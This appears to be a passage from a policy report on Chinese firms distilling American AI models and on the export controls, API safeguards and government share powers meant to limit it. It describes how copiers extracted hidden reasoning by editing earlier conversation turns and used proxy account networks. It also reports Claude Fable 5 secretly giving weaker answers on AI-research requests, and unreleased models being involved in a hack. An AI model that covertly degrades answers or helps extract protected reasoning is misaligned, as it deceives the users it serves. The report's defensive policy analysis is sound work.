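Under existing law, the Commerce Department can put a copier on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Just Security argues that the evidence about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard. It recommends listing the three companies first and freezing their assets only if they continue. The government reportedly held back additions to the list in June 2026, and in November Hansen was still calling on it to list the copiers.

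Zhipu's case suggests that listing alone achieves little. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accuses it of a large campaign in the summer of 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The finding shows that a listed company can keep improving its models and publishing them, though not that Zhipu learned the skill from Claude.

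Listing a copier under export controls stops American companies from knowingly supplying it, but a distiller gets outputs by hiding who it is. Listing also makes chips harder to buy, though listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks and can rent chips in other countries. A rule that automatically extends the restrictions to subsidiaries would help, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

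A rule on rented chips, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says it wants to stop companies from getting round the existing limits by using data centres elsewhere (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

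The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' computing power. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them in one data centre or a linked group. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their student on 16, so a copier could run many such jobs and stay well below the limit. The limit would matter more for pre-training or large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate for V3 assumes $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours. On 760 chips of similar power, that would take about five months, instead of the two months DeepSeek apparently needed.

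Supporters of H.R. 8283 such as FDD Action (2026) describe distillation as a loophole in the chip controls, because a Chinese company can copy an American model instead of training its own. This is partly right, but the copier still needs chips to serve its customers, so stricter chip controls make copying less useful. These controls affect every Chinese developer, including any that never copied a model, because the November rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not on how it trained its models.

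## Restricting access to outputs, and the measured effect

Sanctions and lawsuits usually come after a copier has saved the outputs. The developer can act sooner because it decides who gets an account and what the API sends back. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures suggesting that copiers now extract far less of their models' reasoning. It is harder to tell whether this has made the copiers' own models worse.

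### Checks on accounts

The simplest control is to refuse someone an account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it said it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Such checks can stop fraudsters from opening accounts, but they do little against a reseller with stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a real customer.

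A stricter option is to offer a model only to selected organisations. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But a developer that restricts every model this way loses most of its customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and giving people easy access to products.

Developers also look for groups of accounts that send similar requests. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) says that OpenAI has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

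These counts measure the developers' effort, not how much copying they prevent. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace the accounts they lose. The speed of a ban probably matters more, because the copier keeps whatever it collected beforehand. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning that began by the first week of July. If OpenAI took even half the time between then and publication to stop it, the operators had more than a month to collect data.

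A copier banned by one developer can go to another, so developers also share information. Anthropic passes technical indicators of copying campaigns to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares similar indicators with other providers. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes the wider cooperation. These measures don't affect transcripts that a vendor has already saved and can sell to anyone.

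### Hidden reasoning and the "preserved thinking" rule

Developers can also make each reply less useful for training, mainly by hiding the reasoning trace. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls these traces a prime target. Muennighoff and colleagues could train on Gemini's traces because Google used to show them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests Google started hiding them because it feared distillation.

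In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. OpenAI found that exact traces gave a similar advantage in cybersecurity, which persisted after some further reinforcement learning. Hiding the traces therefore makes copying less effective, but a student that scores 71.8% is still good at programming. How much of that ability came from Claude depends on the student's score before the training.

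Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and returns it to API customers in a "thinking block". Customers can't read the block, but they send it back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Copiers had found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now prevents this by checking that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returning an error if anything has changed.

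The rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. The rule also covers access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which matters because the fraudulent networks spread their requests over cloud platforms too.

Honest developers have good reasons to edit a conversation. For example, if Claude works on a large piece of software for several hours, a company's program may replace the older messages with a summary because the conversation has become very long. In the API, this edit looks like the ones copiers make. Anthropic thinks such summaries are probably the most common reason programs will need changes, and it offers its own summarising feature as a replacement. Customers can also choose to have the affected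 blocks removed instead of getting an error, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Anthropic's own products, such as its programming tool Claude Code, handle all this automatically, so the extra work falls on companies that build their own tools on Claude. Some of those tools compete with Anthropic's.

On several recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. A copier that loses an account therefore can't easily use its saved blocks from a new one. The restriction also protects ordinary customers, because a leaked transcript no longer exposes private information in the reasoning.

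O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI has a rule much like preserved thinking. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning in general, because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. This is a good argument against hiding it but a weaker one against the new rules, which don't hide anything customers could read before. A summary might warn a customer that an agent is about to delete a database, but the customer can't check whether a summary has left such a warning out.

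### Anthropic's results of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its new methods had reduced the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%, according to early evidence. It had made three changes, which 许 describes:

- Preserved thinking and related limits on access to the reasoning. For example, older Claude models can no longer read the traces of newer ones.
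- A two-stage classifier, a program that recognises attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. It runs on most of Anthropic's main commercial models.
- Higher costs for repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

The figure measures reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes the same claim, quoting Anthropic as saying that the number of these tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The description attached to Anthropic's post makes a broader claim, that the company has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. That doesn't follow, because a student model can also learn from ordinary answers, grades and tasks, which a count of reasoning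 tokens leaves out.

The fall could also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign would make the defences seem more effective than they are.

Even a 99% cut might leave a large copier with plenty of data. If a cut of 90% to 99% applied equally to the exchanges in Anthropic's earlier counts, Alibaba's 151 million would shrink to between 1.5 million and 15 million, still more than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. The 3.4 million that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February would shrink to between 34,000 and 340,000, which might hinder Moonshot much more. This comparison is rough because many exchanges never contained usable reasoning, and Alibaba presumably had some reason to collect so many.

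Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, close to the rate of the safeguard that stops Claude from helping with biological weapons. But extraction attempts may be so rare that many of the blocked requests would still be innocent. If 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 innocent requests. Even if the classifier caught every attempt, about half of the blocked requests would be innocent.

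Anthropic admits that some legitimate customers will pay for blocked requests. A company that sends a million ordinary requests a month might have up to 1,000 blocked. At the three cents per reply assumed earlier, this would cost it no more than $30, and the interruptions would probably bother it more than the charge.

Anthropic says its defences have also cost it a meaningful amount of revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At $15 per million, each trillion output tokens would bring in $15 million, though input tokens are cheaper. The eight campaign counts listed earlier total about 0.4 trillion tokens, assuming an average reply of 2,000. Either the exchanges were much longer than that or Anthropic turned away a lot of traffic that isn't in those counts, so the earlier cost estimates may be several times too low. Anthropic adds that the industry's incentives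 favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

It also accepts that distillers can switch to another developer's less protected model, so the data taken from Claude could fall by 99% while the total they collect falls by much less. This is why Anthropic has urged other developers and the companies that host models to adopt similar defences.

### OpenAI's tests

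OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI tested its safeguards with automated attacks that adapted to the defences. Webindia123 reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

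At a success rate of 0.2%, a copier that made a million attempts would still get 2,000 traces, twice as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train their student. But it would also fail 998,000 times, which should be easy to notice. The safeguards on individual replies therefore make the checks on accounts more effective, because a copier has to make many more attempts to get the same data.

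OpenAI knows exactly how many attacks it tried in its test, but real copiers may use better ones. Anthropic's count does come from real copiers, although the company can't know how many it missed.

### Altered and watermarked answers

A developer can also change the answers themselves, for example by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from training on the text, but it may later help show, for example in a lawsuit, that a model was trained on it.

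Other methods are meant to make the text less useful for training. For example, according to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that the API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, presumably so that a model trained on those sessions would learn to call them.

Independent tests of such methods have been discouraging. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang compared nine versions of three kinds of defence, which reworded the teacher's answers, replaced some with wrong ones, or cut information out of them. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Each student had 7 billion parameters and trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts. Jiang tested each student on maths, code and conversation, which gave 27 results.

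Only one of the 27 results showed substantial protection. Removing the reasoning lowered the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4%. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without any defence, and sometimes did slightly better. It scored 69.4% in maths even after the heaviest rewording. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberate errors, which no developer could do to paying customers, lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but did not harm its programming.

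The models were small and closely related, so the exact scores may not apply to Claude or GPT-6. But Jiang's copier used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on whatever came back. A defence that fails against this method is unlikely to stop a large company.

Removing the reasoning didn't hurt the student's programming in Jiang's test, but summarising it lowered the score of Anthropic's student on SWE-bench Verified by 8.6 points. The results probably differ because Jiang's students only wrote short functions, while SWE-bench Verified involves fixing bugs in large programs, which takes a lot of investigation that never appears in the final code.

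Libon and colleagues studied a subtler method called antidistillation sampling, in which the teacher favours words expected to make a student trained on them perform worse. In earlier tests, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%, already a large loss for customers. The protection became much weaker when Libon and colleagues assumed a slightly more capable copier than the earlier tests had. They conclude that saying a defence "works" means little without specifying the attacker, and warn that policymakers could get a false sense of security. A government that accepts such a defence as proof of compliance should therefore ask which attacks the developer has tried against it.

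### The separate dispute over Claude Fable 5

Press reports often confuse these safeguards with limits that Anthropic placed in June 2026 on what Claude Fable 5 would help people do. The system card, a safety document published with the model, disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would not know when this happened. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

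These limits would not have affected someone copying a model by collecting its solutions to maths problems, but they might have affected an academic who asked how to organise a training cluster, even if nobody ever trained a model on the answer. They were better suited to restricting another use that Anthropic alleges, in which Alibaba had Claude assist with its own research on model design.

Researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while weakening everyone else's. Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy the next day.

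*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new arrangement, under which Fable visibly passes a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and released more quickly.

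This answered Ball's complaint but not Howard's, since Anthropic still decides who can use its best model for help with AI research. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Defences that secretly alter answers to hinder distillation could draw the same complaint, because honest customers may also get worse answers without knowing it.

### A late model at Zhipu

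Only the copiers could test directly whether the new safeguards weaken their models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried in The Business Times, offers a rough substitute for a direct test.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not yet done so. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If this is right, Zhipu relied on American outputs enough that losing access to them helped delay its flagship, which would be better evidence of distillation's value than the size of any campaign.

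The timing is consistent with Anthropic's measures having delayed GLM-5.5. Anthropic introduced preserved thinking at the end of August and announced its other measures by mid-October, before the model was due. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for existing customers, so it probably doesn't explain why the model was already late, unless some data centres cut off Chinese customers early. The source expected the rule to delay the model further, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

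But a single anonymous source blamed the safeguards, and only in part. Reuters presents the details as showing that American efforts against distillation have slowed Chinese AI development, a broad claim to base on one model. Somebody close to Zhipu might also prefer to blame American safeguards than its own engineers. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's latest release, and a project that much larger could easily run late for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

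On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, better engineering has offset some of the delay's effect.

Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. This is a forecast about access to chips only, and it provides no evidence about restrictions on outputs.

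tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list many other things that contribute to Chinese models, including domestic chips, talent and data, smuggled chips, espionage, and everyday help from American models. They still think distillation deserves particular attention, because its influence is plausibly large and it is easier to fix than most of the others. One late release can't separate all these causes. A comparison between companies would be more informative, because the chip rule applies to every Chinese developer. If the safeguards matter, the companies that drew most heavily on Claude should now fall behind Chinese rivals that never did.

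## What an ownership veto still protects, and powers that could be added

Vetoes based on ownership are still useful, even if a rival can gain much of a model's ability through ordinary API accounts and no safeguard stops this completely. But parts of the argument against these vetoes are right and affect which further powers a government might want.

### The argument that the vetoes are pointless

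The American government could block a foreign company from buying OpenAI, but that veto would not stop the company from copying OpenAI's models from their outputs, which is much cheaper. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in a March 2026 funding round, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. On the price assumptions used earlier, the outputs that Moonshot allegedly took from Claude between May and July would have cost about $690,000. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be less than 0.01% of OpenAI's valuation.

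The cheap route also seems to produce models good enough for a lot of commercial work. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, using an average of four benchmark scores adjusted so that the best result of each era counts as 100. Llama 2, an early open-weight model, scored 39.9 when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both kinds of model can now do tasks that take less than eight hours.

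If the ability reaches the rival anyway, blocking a sale costs the developer's shareholders a buyer and gains the public nothing.

This argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that a copy is nearly as good as what a buyer would get, and that copying would be equally easy whoever owned the developer.

### How far behind the copies are

Nobody publishes a measure of how far copies lag behind the models they were copied from. The closest substitute is the gap between open-weight and closed models, because several of the Chinese developers accused of copying publish their weights. This substitute is rough because open-weight models also reflect their developers' own engineering, and some come from companies that nobody has accused, such as Amazon.

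*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each major open-weight release, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. At their releases, the original DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

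By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by 29 days to 93, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody does, so a figure from the day of a release understates the usual gap.

Averages over longer periods are somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI puts the mean lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do them. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). But Mozilla finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends measured over such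 short periods often don't hold, though, and imitation alone probably wouldn't let open models overtake the models they copy.

Benchmarks probably overstate how capable the copies are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public data, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private data. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not. A copier can also aim its prompts at the skills that well-known tests measure, and distillation works best on the tasks those prompts cover.

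A sale of the weights would remove this lag, because the buyer could run the developer's best model the same day. For models already on the market, a veto over such a sale therefore protects a lead of roughly three to six months, and perhaps more on work that public tests don't measure.

The value of an ownership veto depends on what the government wants. If it wants its country's companies to stay ahead, a lead that each new release renews is valuable even though every ability eventually spreads. If it wants to keep a hostile group from getting a model capable of serious cyberattacks, the veto can only delay that.

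In August, the UK's AI safety institute estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry measured the gap for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a six-month lead is no longer a safe assumption, citing the Zhipu model that matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools after five months. These figures disagree less than they seem to, because the five-month figure measures a single skill and another comes from an index of many tests.

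The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A model that is months behind can still do damage, so the delay helps only if people use it to repair their software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

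### Models that nobody outside can query

Distillation needs a model's outputs, so outsiders can't use it to copy a model that only the developer's staff use. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Raschka also warns that developers may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. The true lead is therefore longer than estimated, by an amount outsiders can't measure.

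Ownership vetoes protect these models well. Anyone who buys the company gets them, and the illustrative clause already covers the sale of their weights.

A copier may still obtain some of an unreleased model's ability by distilling smaller models that the developer sells, if the developer used the unreleased model to train them. The developer may also publish some of the model's outputs, such as proofs, although a few hundred documents are much less useful to a copier than being able to query the model. A veto also does not address the risks of using a model inside the company. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

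People at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some favour offering outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or business, without giving them the underlying model. Someone could still train a copy on those products' outputs, but the copy would probably learn a narrower range of skills. A government would then care more about who owns the developers, because more of their models' abilities would be available only inside the company.

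### What a buyer gets besides the model

A buyer would also get the developer's staff, computing power, code and research plans, whereas a distiller gets a partial copy of one model and has to start again when the next one comes out.

An ownership veto also protects data on how customers respond to the model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training models directly on users' feedback. A copier can save the teacher's answers but doesn't see which answers millions of other customers accepted, corrected or threw away. A buyer of the company would have that information and keep receiving it.

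A veto alone doesn't keep all this together, because engineers can resign and join a rival without triggering any part of the illustrative clause. But a rival would struggle to hire most of a developer's staff one by one, and they would arrive without the chips or the weights.

The veto over a change of control may also add less than it appears to. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. A hostile buyer therefore couldn't get a majority of those votes by buying shares on the stock market. The founders would have to agree to sell, and if the buyer were foreign, CFIUS could already review the purchase.

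In the United States, the special share would mainly add a veto over domestic buyers. It would matter more for a sale of the weights alone, which CFIUS probably couldn't review. A government that could obtain only one veto might reasonably choose a veto over the sale of weights.

### Who decides how easy copying is

Whoever controls a developer decides who gets an account, how much of the model's reasoning customers see, and how much to spend on catching copiers. A new owner could help a rival copy the model without selling it anything unusual, by restoring visible reasoning traces, relaxing identity checks and cutting the team that investigates suspicious accounts. Each change would look like an ordinary business decision.

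So a veto over a change of control also gives some protection against distillation, because it can block a buyer who would deliberately relax the rules on access to the model. This is perhaps the best reply to the claim that vetoes are pointless, because it holds even if copying is cheap and the copies are good.

An ownership veto gives no protection against the present owners, who can save money by neglecting their defences against copying. A government with a financial stake could have a similar incentive. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government its own interest in whether to limit a model's release. A government with 5% of the shares would lose a little money every time it asked the company to turn customers away.

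### Copiers can switch developers

A special share binds one company, but copiers can choose among several companies' models. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list the models that each of six Chinese companies allegedly distilled. According to the advisory, DeepSeek and Moonshot used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI; Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu used Anthropic's and OpenAI's; and MiniMax used Anthropic's and Google's. The lists contain mistakes about dates, as discussed earlier, but the general pattern is plausible. The agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks a request.

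If a government held a share in Anthropic alone and used it to stop all distillation of Claude, all six companies would still have at least one other source. They would lose something, because the agencies say the companies try to take the best features of each model. But a model that is well behind two others can still learn a great deal from the weaker of the two.

The government could try to obtain a stake in every leading developer. OpenAI's proposal for a public stake envisaged that they would all contribute equally, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Even a stake in every leading American developer would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which any company in the world can download and use as a teacher model.

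### Powers that a special share could add

A special share can cover everyday business as well as sales and mergers, so a government could ask for powers that deal more directly with distillation. The table compares five of them. The triggers and time limits are examples invented for this report, although some of the powers resemble published recommendations.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides, and how fast | Cost to customers and researchers |
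|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to weaker access rules | The company proposes to relax a protection on an agreed list | The government, within 10 working days; silence counts as consent | New features and markets arrive later |
| Security duty with audits | None, because the duty is continuous | An outside auditor, once a year; the government then has 30 days to order repairs | More identity checks; auditors may see customers' requests |
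| Reports of campaigns | The company's staff identify a campaign of more than 50,000 exchanges | Nobody has to decide; the company reports within 72 hours | Some customers' data reach the government |
| Consent to permitted distillation | The company plans to let or help another company train on its outputs | The government, within 30 days | Partnerships take longer; academics need a general exemption |
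| A say over release | The company plans to offer a new frontier model to outsiders | The government, within 30 days, after tests | Everyone waits for the model |

**Access rules.** A company should need the government's consent only to weaken a protection, for example by showing full reasoning traces or selling in a country it used to exclude. It needs to be able to tighten its rules at once, because at the peak rate that Anthropic alleges, Alibaba could collect about 40 million exchanges during a two-week wait for permission.

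The list of protections would also have to be short and specific. In June, Anthropic ended its secret limits on help with AI research one day after researchers protested. If those limits had been on the list, researchers might have received deliberately weakened answers for two more weeks while an official considered the change.

The government could base a **security duty** on the detection methods that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. These include looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large enterprise. Honest customers can show the same patterns. A start-up whose app becomes popular on its first day would probably match the second, so the duty should require the company to investigate such accounts rather than close them automatically.

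The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A special share shouldn't make this compulsory. Most of the altered answers that Jiang tested barely reduced the student model's performance, and a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without warning.

An auditor who sent each question once, from one account, would learn little about how a developer copes with attackers who use thousands of accounts and change their methods when blocked. Developers can also neglect their defences after passing an audit, so the auditor should be able to make unannounced tests.

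**Reports of campaigns.** Reporting burdens customers the least and addresses the problem of copiers switching developers, because the government can pass what it learns to other developers. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, and the House committee also lists sharing threat information among its headings. A reporting threshold of 100,000 exchanges would cover DeepSeek's first alleged campaign of 150,000 but miss a copier who sent the 59,000 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues used. Even a threshold of 50,000 would miss copying split into smaller campaigns if the developer doesn't notice that they belong together.

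The government would also need a rule about what it may do with the reports, because they would contain the prompts of people the developer suspects but who may be innocent. Some of those people would be using resellers only to save money.

**Permitted distillation.** This power is the best suited to a veto because companies rarely license others to train on a model's outputs, and each licence has a date and a contract that the company knows about in advance. The main difficulty is defining a derived model and exempting harmless ones. A month's delay would matter little to a multi-year agreement like Apple's with Google, but it could ruin a student's summer project, so academics should be exempt without having to apply.

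**Release.** A power to block a model's release would do more against distillation than any other on the list, since nobody can distil a model that the developer never offers. It would also do the most harm to everyone else, because it would stop legitimate use along with copying. The events of 2026 give some idea of what it would involve.

The US government has shown that it can block or delay AI models. In April, after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* complained that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. But according to Tom's Hardware, export controls later kept Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disabled worldwide for most of June, the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model. OpenAI then delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, after the Commerce Secretary reportedly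 warned its chief executive not to release the model without approval. Euronews (2026) also mentions an executive order that sets up a security review of advanced models before release.

(The interruption probably explains the two different dates for Fable's release in the dispute over Kimi K3. It also helps Moonshot's case, because the company could have used Fable for only a few days in June.)

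The government held no share in either company, yet it apparently already had the power to stop a release. It lacked a clear procedure. The June controls cut off every customer in the world, including American hospitals and universities that had nothing to do with distillation. A clause in a special share could at least set a deadline and require reasons, though a statute could do that just as well.

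### Whether these powers belong in a share or in general law

Supporters of public ownership see shares as a way to influence AI companies, as well as a source of money. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* quotes Senator Sanders' argument that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Sanders' bill covers every important American AI company, so it would also avoid the weakness of a share in a single company. But it would give the government half the votes, enough to block anything that needs a majority, and investors would be right to see that this transfers much more control than a special share.

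The R Street Institute objects to government shares of any size because they make the government both regulator and shareholder. One example it gives is the French carmaker Renault, whose board wanted to keep one vote per share in 2015. The French state preferred a law that gave long-term shareholders like itself double votes, so it spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20% and used it to block the board's proposal. R Street asks whether a government with shares in AI developers would put similar pressure on their models' answers.

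The example concerns an ordinary stake, but it may be more worrying for special shares. France had to spend a large sum to get its way, while the holder of a special share can refuse consent without spending anything. The danger depends on which actions require the holder's consent. A veto over selling weights gives an official very little influence over what a model says about the government, but with a veto over each release, the official can withhold consent until the company changes the model's answers, and the public might never find out.

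One argument for using a share is enforcement. An act that breaches the charter is void, at least on paper, while a government that relies on statutory orders may have to undo a completed deal. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued in February to enforce a presidential order that two Chinese companies sell their interests in Jupiter Systems. It was the first case of its kind in a federal district court. A share can also come with a board seat, as it does at U.S. Steel.

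However, a government first has to get the share. The U.S. government got its share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving a foreign takeover, and no foreign company is trying to buy OpenAI or Anthropic. Without such a deal, the government would have to persuade the developer, pay it or pass a law. Even OpenAI's voluntary offer might need an act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. If Congress has to act anyway, it could impose the same duties on every developer directly.

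Dechert also thinks current American policy may favour narrow, concrete conditions over broad, open-ended agreements. That is a reason not to put all five powers into one share, and the speed the work requires is a stronger one. OpenAI alone may act against 10,000 accounts in a week. If an official spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 1,600 hours, a week's work for about 42 people. The copiers would keep collecting outputs until a decision was made.

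A veto works for decisions that a company makes rarely and can postpone, such as selling its weights or licensing a partner to train on its outputs. A special share could reasonably cover both, and perhaps also the removal of a few listed protections. But a developer makes decisions about access to its model all day, mostly by software. For those decisions, a government needs standards that apply continuously, and they would do much more good in a law that binds every developer than in one company's charter.

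Such a law may take a long time. The House bill and the BLADE Act target copiers and would impose no security duty on developers, and the bill Johnson reported in October would only produce guidance. Until Congress passes something stronger, a government already negotiating a share for other reasons could also ask for the duty to report campaigns. That duty would cover only one developer's records. But according to the agencies' lists, all six accused companies used Claude, so the government could learn a lot about the rest from even one well-chosen developer.
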